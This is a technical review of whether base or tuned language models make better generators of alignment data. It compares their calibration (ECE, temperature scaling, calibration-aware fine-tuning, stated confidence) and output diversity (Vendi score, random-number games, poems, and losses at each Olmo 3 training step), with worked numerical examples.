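# Which model should generate alignment data, given that tuning distorts calibration and diversity

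## What is being chosen, and how are calibration and diversity measured?

Alignment data is text that shapes the behaviour or values of a language model. At first people wrote most of it, including most of the roughly 10,000 example answers used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The later, fully open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, most of them generated by other language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives both figures.

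Anyone building an alignment dataset has to choose a generator, the model that writes the data. The model trained on that data is the student. The generator can be a base model, which has only learned to predict text, or a tuned model. Base models reflect the spread of human writing but follow instructions poorly, while tuned models do what the prompt asks but tend to be overconfident and repetitive.

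### From base model to tuned model

In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, which is a sensible guess about how the text continues. To get a base model to do a task, people show it a few finished examples and let it extend the pattern (few-shot prompting).

Tuning usually combines three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. Preference tuning raises the probability of responses like those that people or models rated higher. In the original version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from the ratings how to score text, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the scoring model and raises the probability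 of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards the model when a program can confirm the result, for instance a correct sum or code that passes its tests.

Each training step produces a model that could serve as a generator. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the models from every step for one family. Their Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and their Instruct model answers at once; both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The order of steps also varies between developers. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. "Tuned model" can therefore refer to many different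 checkpoints, and a result about one may not hold for the next.

A recent base model is not a clean sample of human writing. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put instruction data and step-by-step reasoning traces into the later part of base training to prepare the model for tuning. For some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, the developer never released a base version.

### Four kinds of data

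*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) represents an alignment dataset as a collection of triples (x, y, s), where x is a prompt, y is a set of candidate responses, and s is the set of preference signals from an evaluator. The triples cover three kinds of data, namely prompts, responses, and labeled preference pairs. The fourth kind, not covered by the triples, is documents, or running text such as articles and stories, which the student trains on the same way it trained on its original corpus.

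Prompts, responses, preference pairs and documents have different requirements, and a different model can write each. A prompt only has to be a plausible request, and the generator doesn't have to be able to answer it correctly. A response has to be good, because the student model learns to copy it. A preference pair needs two responses that differ in some informative way, and a label that does not overstate how much better one of them is. Documents presumably have to cover many situations in many voices, or the student picks up one author's habits.

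Song also points out that alignment training acts only on responses that some model sampled, so the generator limits what training can teach. If every candidate makes the same mistake, no label can teach the student to avoid it. A stronger outside model may also write answers that the student would rarely produce, and this mismatch weakens the training signal. Sampling from the student (on-policy data) removes the mismatch but requires more computation and yields some poor samples.

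Models have replaced people more for some of these kinds of data than for others. Lambert judges that synthetic text has largely replaced human-written example responses, while leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Three early choices

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) took both prompts and responses from base GPT-3. They started from 175 hand-written tasks, showed the model eight tasks at a time, and had it write new ones, keeping an instruction only if its wording did not overlap too much with an earlier one. This gave 52,445 instructions. They used the base model because they wanted GPT-3 to learn to follow instructions from its own output.

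One of the team then checked a random sample of 200 examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. When a tuned model, InstructGPT's third version, rewrote the outputs for the same prompts, the student trained on them did 10% better in human evaluation. This looks like an early sign that base models are adequate for prompts and weak on responses. However, the tuned model was also the strongest one available, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of capability. The base model's output was also unbalanced by default. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 mostly generated sentences without errors, so Wang and colleagues had to choose the answer first and then generate an input to match.

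Three months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, reused the 175 seed tasks but had text-davinci-003, the same tuned model that had rewritten those outputs, write everything. They justify this choice only by saying that Self-Instruct suggests using "an existing strong language model", and they list the alternatives among their open questions. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on them acquired text-davinci-003's skill and also its tendency to give shorter answers than ChatGPT.

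The Stanford Alpaca README reports that, in a preliminary comparison, Alpaca's examples were "much more diverse" than Self-Instruct's. This is some evidence against the view that tuned models always write narrower data. But the team also wrote a new prompt and asked for 20 instructions at once, which may help a model avoid repeating itself, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the generator from the effect of how they used it.

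*Constitutional AI* is a method for training a harmless assistant from written principles in place of human labels on harm. It is easy to remember as a case of a helpful tuned model writing the data, but Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used several generators:

- **Prompts.** Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A base model, working from a few examples, wrote another 140,335.
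- **Responses.** A model tuned by RLHF for helpfulness alone answered each prompt, criticised its answer against a principle and rewrote it, four times over.
- **Preference pairs.** A base model fine-tuned on those revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers, wrote the pairs. The same model was the starting point for reinforcement learning, and Bai and colleagues suspected that pairs resembling its own output would train it better.
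- **Labels.** A base model saw each pair as options A and B, and its probabilities for the two letters became the label.

Bai and colleagues did give a reason for the labels that concerns calibration. They expected a base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions to be fairly trustworthy. Using those probabilities directly worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. They also tried having the helpful RLHF model reason in writing before it chose. Its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1, and students trained on them gave more extreme responses, so the team limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. They attribute the extreme probabilities to the written reasoning, which commits the model to an option before it gives a probability. The variant shows that overconfident labels are harmful, but because it changed both the model and the procedure, it doesn't show how much of the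 overconfidence came from tuning.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) states the condition formally. Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and f(X) the model's confidence in it. Then, for every level of confidence p that occurs,

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p.$$

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

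The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into L groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers. In the notation of *Attended Temperature Scaling* (2018),

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{|B_l|}{N} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_l) - \mathrm{conf}(B_l) \bigr|.$$

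Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Accuracy in the first bin is 70%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. Accuracy in the second is 60%, so the gap is zero. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes that ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model had reported 50% confidence on those first 60 answers, the ECE would also be 0.12, but from underconfidence. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that binning can also make the measured error smaller than the true one, because errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 at 60% confidence and gets 35 right. With a separate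 bin for each group, the ECE is 0.10. With a single wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the measured ECE is 0.

One must also choose which kind of confidence to measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probability a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can do well on one and badly on another. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that, even with the same answers, whether stated confidence or word probability looks better can depend on how one runs the comparison.

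A generator's word probabilities determine how often each answer appears in a sample, and they can serve directly as preference labels, as in *Constitutional AI*. Its stated confidence becomes part of the text that the student learns to imitate. Errors in the word probabilities are easier to repair. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one fitted constant, corrected most of the miscalibration in image and document classifiers without changing which answer ranks first. This method can correct a preference label, but not a training example that already contains the words "I am certain".

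### Measuring diversity

Ideally, we would measure a generator's distributional coverage, which is how much of the range of acceptable outputs it produces and whether it produces them in reasonable proportions. Nobody has the full list of acceptable outputs for an open-ended prompt, so researchers instead sample several responses to the same prompt and measure how much they differ.

The simplest measure, distinct n-grams, divides the number of different n-word sequences in the sample by the total number of sequences. It depends on length, so some researchers use a version that compares the count with what random draws from the vocabulary would give. Either way it registers wording only. Mean pairwise embedding distance tries to get at meaning. A separate model turns each of K responses into a vector e, placing texts with similar content close together, and the measure is one minus the average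 cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

A value near 0 means that the responses all say much the same thing.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a third measure from ecology, where researchers express biodiversity as an effective number of species. One puts the similarity of every pair among n outputs into an n × n matrix, divides it by n, finds the eigenvalues λ, and computes

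$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr).$$

The score runs from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. If 16 outputs form four unrelated groups of four identical texts, the matrix has four non-zero eigenvalues of 4/16 each, and the score is 4. If one of the four texts instead appears 13 times and the other three once each, the non-zero eigenvalues are 13/16 and three of 1/16, and the score drops to 1.99. Both samples contain four different texts, but the second scores about the same as an even split between two unrelated texts. Researchers call this concentration on a few typical answers mode collapse.

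Mean pairwise distance also distinguishes these two samples (0.80 versus 0.35), but it rises more slowly as variety grows. Eight pairs of identical texts, with the pairs unrelated to each other, would double the Vendi score to 8 but raise the mean distance only from 0.80 to 0.93.

Different diversity measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 stories per prompt from the Olmo 3 models. From the base model to the finished Think model, the length-corrected n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The tuned model's stories were more alike even though their wording was more varied. The fall in embedding distance is more worrying for alignment data, and a dataset builder who measured only vocabulary would have missed it.

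### Quality against coverage

None of these scores measures the quality of an output. A generator that produced random words would score very well, so Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing their score with a measure of quality. Part of a base model's variety is variety of mistakes, so where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues also compute diversity over the correct outputs alone. No such check exists for contested questions of value. On those questions the scores have another limitation, because they can show that the range of answers has narrowed but not which points of view dropped out.

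The story-writing test shows the tradeoff between quality and variety most clearly. A judge model preferred the tuned Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but both tuned models had lost about 63% of the base model's variety. RL-Zero, which had no SFT or preference tuning, kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. A generator needs quality because the student imitates its output, and it needs coverage because the student cannot learn from cases missing from the data. Tuning generally improves quality but reduces coverage. The open questions are how much coverage is lost, whether the loss reaches the student, and for which of the four kinds of data the gain in quality justifies it.

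## Does tuning make a model's confidence less reliable?

Tuning usually makes a model's confidence less reliable, if confidence means the probability the model assigns to its answers. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning tend to make those probabilities too extreme, while supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration or restore it, depending on the data. A model can also state its confidence in words, and several recent experiments have made those statements more reliable by training for that directly.

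### The GPT-4 plots

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to test GPT-4 before and after post-training. They recorded the probability the model gave each option from A to D, grouped those probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007, close to a perfect 0. After tuning with PPO, an algorithm commonly used for RLHF, it was 0.074. The base and tuned versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of exams, so the higher error doesn't seem to reflect a loss of ability.

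Later studies often report larger errors, partly because they count only the option the model chose, whereas OpenAI counted all four. A model that puts 100% on one option for every question and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.30 if only the chosen options are counted. The rejected options each have a probability of 0 but are correct 10% of the time, so counting all four halves the ECE to (0.30 + 3 × 0.10) / 4 = 0.15.

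Calibration also varies a lot between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. This compares two different models rather than one model before and after tuning, but it suggests that anyone choosing a generator should test the particular model rather than rely on the label "tuned".

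Developers rarely publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* found none in the public reports for nine newer models or families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3. It argues that every benchmark score should come with a calibration score, since most benchmarks already supply the necessary confidence and judgment of correctness. For now, most of what we know about newer models' calibration comes from outside researchers who test open models.

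### What a temperature can repair

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had found the same problem at Anthropic before OpenAI published its plots. Their base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the larger ones more so. A model they had tuned by RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated. However, a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed it on three different evaluations. In terms of probabilities, a temperature T replaces each $p_i$ with

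$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If a model puts 95% on one option and splits the rest evenly among three others, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 95% to 63%.

The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the base model's probabilities and left the information in them intact. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a tuned model's probabilities as labels, but Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

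Changing the temperature can't help if tuning has changed which answer ranks first. *Represented but misread* compares six open base models with their tuned versions on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but their answers did not, and tuning made the answers worse on average. Often the answers ranked the texts the wrong way round. But on a second task, judging whether statements with and without "not" were true, several base models answered poorly and tuning corrected their answers. When the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts, base models adjusted their odds too little and most tuned models adjusted them too much.

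Base models are also poorly calibrated under some conditions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration when the prompt listed lettered options, and better calibration when it also included a few worked examples. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse because the models were biased against choosing it. When the models judged their own answers without any examples, their probabilities were also poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. A base model that labels preference pairs therefore needs a suitable prompt format, such as the choice between A and B in *Constitutional AI*.

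### Which training step does the damage?

The early evidence pointed to supervised fine-tuning. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model for three epochs (passes through the data) on either Alpaca, which a tuned OpenAI model wrote, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They cut both datasets to the same size. They measured ECE on next-word prediction, on recalling names in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU.

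Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and more epochs made it worse still. Training on Alpaca did the most harm. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca lacks variety. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. They call this explanation mostly intuition, and the two datasets differ in other ways too. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, did much less harm. On MMLU, one epoch on OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated than the base model.

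Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca and found no significant further damage to its calibration. This doesn't establish that RLHF is harmless, because they used LoRA for the RLHF run, which their own results show to be protective, and started from a model whose calibration had already suffered.

In more recent work, researchers mostly attribute the loss of reliability to preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, with more than 650 tests on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest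 group. If 35 of the 50 responses agree, confidence is 70%, and if the model is well calibrated, its most common answer will be right on about 70% of such questions.

This is probably the most relevant measure for a generator, because it captures the proportions in which answers would appear in a dataset. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, did well on it when they answered directly, but many tuned models did not and were typically overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models built on Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with only SFT were fairly well calibrated, while the version that also went through DPO was very poorly calibrated.

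They attribute the difference to the training objective. Pretraining and SFT both minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that follows. Take a model that gives 70% to an answer that is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, so training pushes the model towards the correct figure. A reward for correct answers has no such effect. Suppose the other answer is right the remaining 40% of the time. A model that splits its responses 60/40 is then right 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, so the reward favours complete confidence.

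The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer, and if the test questions resemble the training data. The second condition may explain most of the conflict with Zhu and colleagues' findings. SFT calibrates a model to its training data, and three epochs on a narrow synthetic dataset can calibrate it to data unlike the test questions.

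Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared the methods directly. They further trained Qwen3-4B, a tuned model whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, on the same data using SFT, DPO or GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. SFT cut its average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and GRPO made its confidence less reliable. This is good evidence that the method matters, but the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

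For maths and trivia questions, Xie and colleagues used the model's own correct answers as the SFT data. When they used the original human-written maths solutions instead, accuracy on those problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Accuracy rose to 94.6% with the model's own solutions.

### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed attempt to repair calibration in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They attribute the problem to what they call preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched their preferences would favour it 70% to 30%, but preference tuning tends to push the ratio well beyond that. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same effect occurs in multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

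They worked with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, three tuned by DPO and one, Vicuna, that they list as tuned by RLHF. For their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), they trained each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with a loss only on the letter of the correct answer. An explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference at this stage, so they left it out. The table shows the results on 2,000 other questions from the same three benchmarks. ECE here counts only the chosen option.

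| Model | Tuning | ECE before | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE after CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy after CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | DPO | 19.53% | 11.26% | 2.39% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | RLHF | 14.22% | 5.98% | 3.79% | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | DPO | 15.55% | 6.65% | 5.44% | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 20.10% | 8.02% | 6.51% | 63.3% | 65.1% |

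CFT reduced the error from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, and accuracy rose slightly. The models also kept most of what preference tuning had taught them. When GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the original models, the CFT versions won between 46% and 62% of the time.

A single temperature worked less well than it had for Kadavath and colleagues, but the comparison depends on the measure. Xiao and colleagues also report an ECE that covers all four options, which is closer to what OpenAI plotted. On that measure, the four models started at 8.7–9.8%, not far from GPT-4's 7.4%, and temperature scaling beat CFT for all four. On a benchmark that neither method had trained on, CFT did better for three of the four models.

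Xiao and colleagues also ask when good calibration costs accuracy. They define a target model π\* as the most accurate model that still has zero calibration error. A model π that is less accurate than the target is in the "calibratable regime", where it can reach zero error without losing accuracy. A more accurate one is in the "non-calibratable regime", where some error has to remain. For a reasonably well-trained model in either regime,

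$$\mathrm{ECE}(\pi) \le 2\,\bigl|\mathrm{ACC}(\pi^*) - \mathrm{ACC}(\pi)\bigr|.$$

If the target's accuracy were 60%, a model with 55% accuracy could have an ECE anywhere from 0 to 0.10. A model with 65% accuracy would have the same upper limit but could not reach 0. The tuned models in the table seem to be in the calibratable regime, since CFT improved both their accuracy and their ECE. When Xiao and colleagues also trained them on the text of the questions, accuracy on the same benchmarks rose to 60–85%, but the error stayed at 4.7–9.9% even with a calibration penalty. They take this as a sign that the models had crossed the threshold. The theory is hard to use for prediction, though, because nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model. Their definition of the target also directly implies that a model above the threshold can't be perfectly calibrated.

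The table is strong evidence that CFT can repair severe overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. It is weak evidence about how overconfident the average tuned model is, because Xiao and colleagues picked these four models for their poor calibration. A follow-up, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), uses the same four models for the same reason. Xiao and colleagues call the problem universal, but they left out the official tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its calibration was decent in their tests. They also leave free-form writing, which makes up most alignment data, to future work.

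### Newer models and written reasoning

Xie and colleagues provide less selective evidence from five tuned models, which they tested on four multiple-choice or classification tasks and three open-answer tasks. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Average ECE was 0.111 for GLM-4 9B, 0.116 for Qwen3 30B, 0.159 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.163 for Qwen3 4B and 0.256 for Gemma 3 4B. The larger model was better calibrated in both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

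The averages combine very different results across tasks. GLM-4's calibration error was only 0.016 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, but 0.315 when it judged its own answers to trivia questions. Xie and colleagues did not test the base versions, so their figures don't show how much of the error came from tuning.

Written reasoning can disturb calibration even in a base model. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models write out their reasoning on maths problems, the models became underconfident. Their most common final answer was nearly always right, but it made up a smaller share of the responses than its accuracy warranted. Tuned models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones. So when a base model writes reasoning traces, how often it gives an answer may not match how likely that answer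 is to be right.

Tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that take images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

### Confidence in words

All the results above concern probabilities, not stated confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than probabilities for instruction-tuned models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found the opposite for models trained with reinforcement learning. Neither comparison isolates the effect of tuning, which would be difficult to do because a base model doesn't reliably answer the question "How sure are you?"

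Ordinary RLVR gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. One remedy is to add a reward for accurate confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method of this kind called RLCR, which uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). For a model that is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

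$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when q = p. A model that is right 60% of the time and claims certainty has an expected penalty of 0.40. If it states 60%, the penalty falls to 0.24.

In practice the results are mixed. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that models trained this way still state only a few different confidence values, and give the same values to right and wrong answers. Its method gets better calibration by reading confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and training that probability directly. This is useful for scoring or filtering data, but it does not by itself make the written text more candid.

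Other training methods have made stated confidence more reliable. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the model mostly stated high confidence before training, whether its answers were right or wrong. Afterwards it stated low confidence in most of its wrong answers and reasoned as accurately as before. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports gains from a fine-tuning method called CalibSFT. The paper sampled several responses per question and averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the most common answer. The ECE of this average fell from 17.6% to 9.7% on familiar kinds of questions and from 30.5% to 18.2% on unfamiliar ones. An error of 18% is still large, but these results suggest that tuning doesn't in itself ruin stated confidence, and that the effect depends on whether the model is trained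 to state its confidence accurately.

### How a generator's confidence gets into the data

Suppose that 70% of people would prefer response A to response B, and that a base model's probabilities match this. If tuning sharpened them by the factor that Kadavath and colleagues had to undo, the 70% would become 89%. Used as a preference label, 89% would make a moderate preference look like a strong one. A developer with some human judgments can use them to fit a temperature and correct the label before training.

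Suppose the same model writes 1,000 responses to a question on which it should take one side 70% of the time. With the same sharpening, about 890 responses will take that side. To fix this, the developer has to change how the model samples or discard some of the responses, since rescaling a number afterwards won't work.

Stated confidence enters the data through hedging and tone. If a generator is right on 60% of some kind of question but writes every answer with the same assurance, the student can't tell from the examples which answers are doubtful. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that models then learn from these confident errors in the next round of training. Hedging every answer equally has the same problem. For this kind of data, it makes sense to check the generator's stated confidence against its accuracy before it generates any data, even if its ECE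 on multiple-choice letters is good.

Confidence also matters when a model filters or grades data. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* summarises *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) as finding that tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A generator that screens its own output will therefore probably let through too many of its mistakes. Using a different model as the judge should reduce this bias, though the judge's calibration also needs checking.

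Every measurement in this section uses questions that have a right answer. Much alignment data instead covers requests with many good responses, or moral and political questions on which people disagree. ECE is undefined for such data, and the closest equivalent is distributional coverage.

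## How much variety and creativity does tuning remove?

In Olmo 3, the model family with the most detailed measurements, the final tuned models kept a little over a third of the base model's variety. Some of the lost variety was mistakes, but correct answers also became more alike, and how much depends heavily on the task. Tuned models can still score higher than base models on measures of variety that count only good outputs, because they produce many more of them.

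*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), an early controlled study, found that RLHF made summaries less varied than SFT did. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, the loss appeared both among responses to the same prompt and across responses to different prompts. The loss across prompts matters for alignment data because it can make a dataset repetitive even if no prompt appears twice. Since the study compared RLHF with SFT, it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed, but later studies start from the base model.

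### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses tasks that reward unpredictability to compare the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions of each. Three versions come from the Tülu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the reinforcement learning that completes it. The fourth is Meta's Llama Instruct, which combines SFT and DPO with rejection sampling (training on the best of several sampled responses).

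In the first test, each model was asked repeatedly for a random integer from 0 to 10, until there were 1,500 valid answers. The base models came fairly close to an even spread. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Llama Instruct gave it most of the time. Measured by χ², the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models. The base models also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to exaggerate an existing bias. Every 70B model was further from an even spread than its 8B counterpart.

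Raising the temperature did not fix this. West and Potts raised it for the 8B tuned models until their probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The numbers they produced were still less even than the base model's, and much of the extra probability went to invalid answers.

They then asked the models for ten random numbers in one response and had them play two games against a program that could see their probabilities. The program played the move that beat the model's most likely one in rock-paper-scissors, and searched the model's most likely hiding place in hide-and-seek. The net score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 in hide-and-seek.

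| Model | Ten numbers, χ² (8B / 70B) | Rock-paper-scissors, net (8B / 70B) | Hide-and-seek, net (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 / 29.2 | −21.6 / −15.0 | 33.8 / 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | 52.3 / 21.8 | −25.4 / −21.3 | −18.2 / 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | 100.8 / 22.9 | −34.9 / −34.0 | −50.0 / −30.2 |
| Tülu, full | 129.1 / 18.3 | −40.1 / −33.6 | −55.2 / −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | 115.1 / 43.6 | −36.9 / −50.1 | −13.0 / −38.0 |

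The number sequences include an exception. At 70B, all three Tülu models spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. A random sequence of ten numbers drawn from eleven values most often contains three repeats, which was also the most common count for both base models. For every tuned model, the most common count was zero, which occurs in only about one in 650 random sequences.

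A tuned model that gives the same answer to a thousand separate requests may still cover the range of answers well if it is asked for a list. The Alpaca team, for example, asked for 20 instructions at a time. But a list that avoids repeats won't reproduce the natural proportions of those answers, and distributional coverage requires both the range and the proportions.

In the games, the base model did best at both sizes. The SFT version came close in rock-paper-scissors but not in hide-and-seek. The base models typically gave their most likely move a probability of about 50%, while the 70B Llama Instruct put almost all the probability on one move in some rounds. All the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

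These tasks are very different from writing alignment data, and West and Potts sometimes worded the instructions slightly differently for the base model. Still, the same weakness would matter if a developer asked a model a thousand times to invent a user, a request or a scenario.

### Poems

West and Potts tested creative writing with three 70B models: the base model, Llama Instruct and the full Tülu model. Each wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, crowdworkers compared pairs of poems from a pool of 15, five per model, with separate comparisons for originality, pleasantness and overall preference.

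The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but the preferred poem on only one. The two tuned models each wrote the most pleasant poem on two topics.

The tuned models' poems have more repetitive openings than the base model's. All five of Llama Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", and its five about coffee use only two different opening lines. Seven of the full Tülu model's ten poems on these topics begin with "In". The base model's ten poems all open differently.

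A contest favours a generator whose quality is uneven, since one good poem in five is enough to win. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15. A base model may therefore suit a developer who samples many outputs and keeps a few, but would be a poor choice for one who keeps everything. The test was also small, with only four topics.

Crowdworkers' preferences correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and essentially not at all with originality (−0.08). If these crowdworkers are typical, training on ordinary preference labels does little or nothing to reward originality.

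### Losses at each training step

The Olmo 3 story-writing results are part of a much larger comparison, in which Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, three stages each of Think and Instruct, and six RL-Zero versions. They used 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions of value. For each prompt they sampled 16 responses, removed any written reasoning and measured how much the final answers differed. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each step, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

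| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished tuned models, so 16 responses from a tuned model had about as much variety as two unrelated ones.

Think lost nearly all of its variety at SFT, while Instruct also lost a large share at DPO. On one set of news summaries, for example, Instruct's embedding distance fell from 0.45 in the base model to 0.28 after SFT and 0.08 after DPO. Both versions went through the same three methods, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two generators, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's had about 2.2 million examples from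 more varied sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The researchers advise against relying on one or two generators if variety matters.

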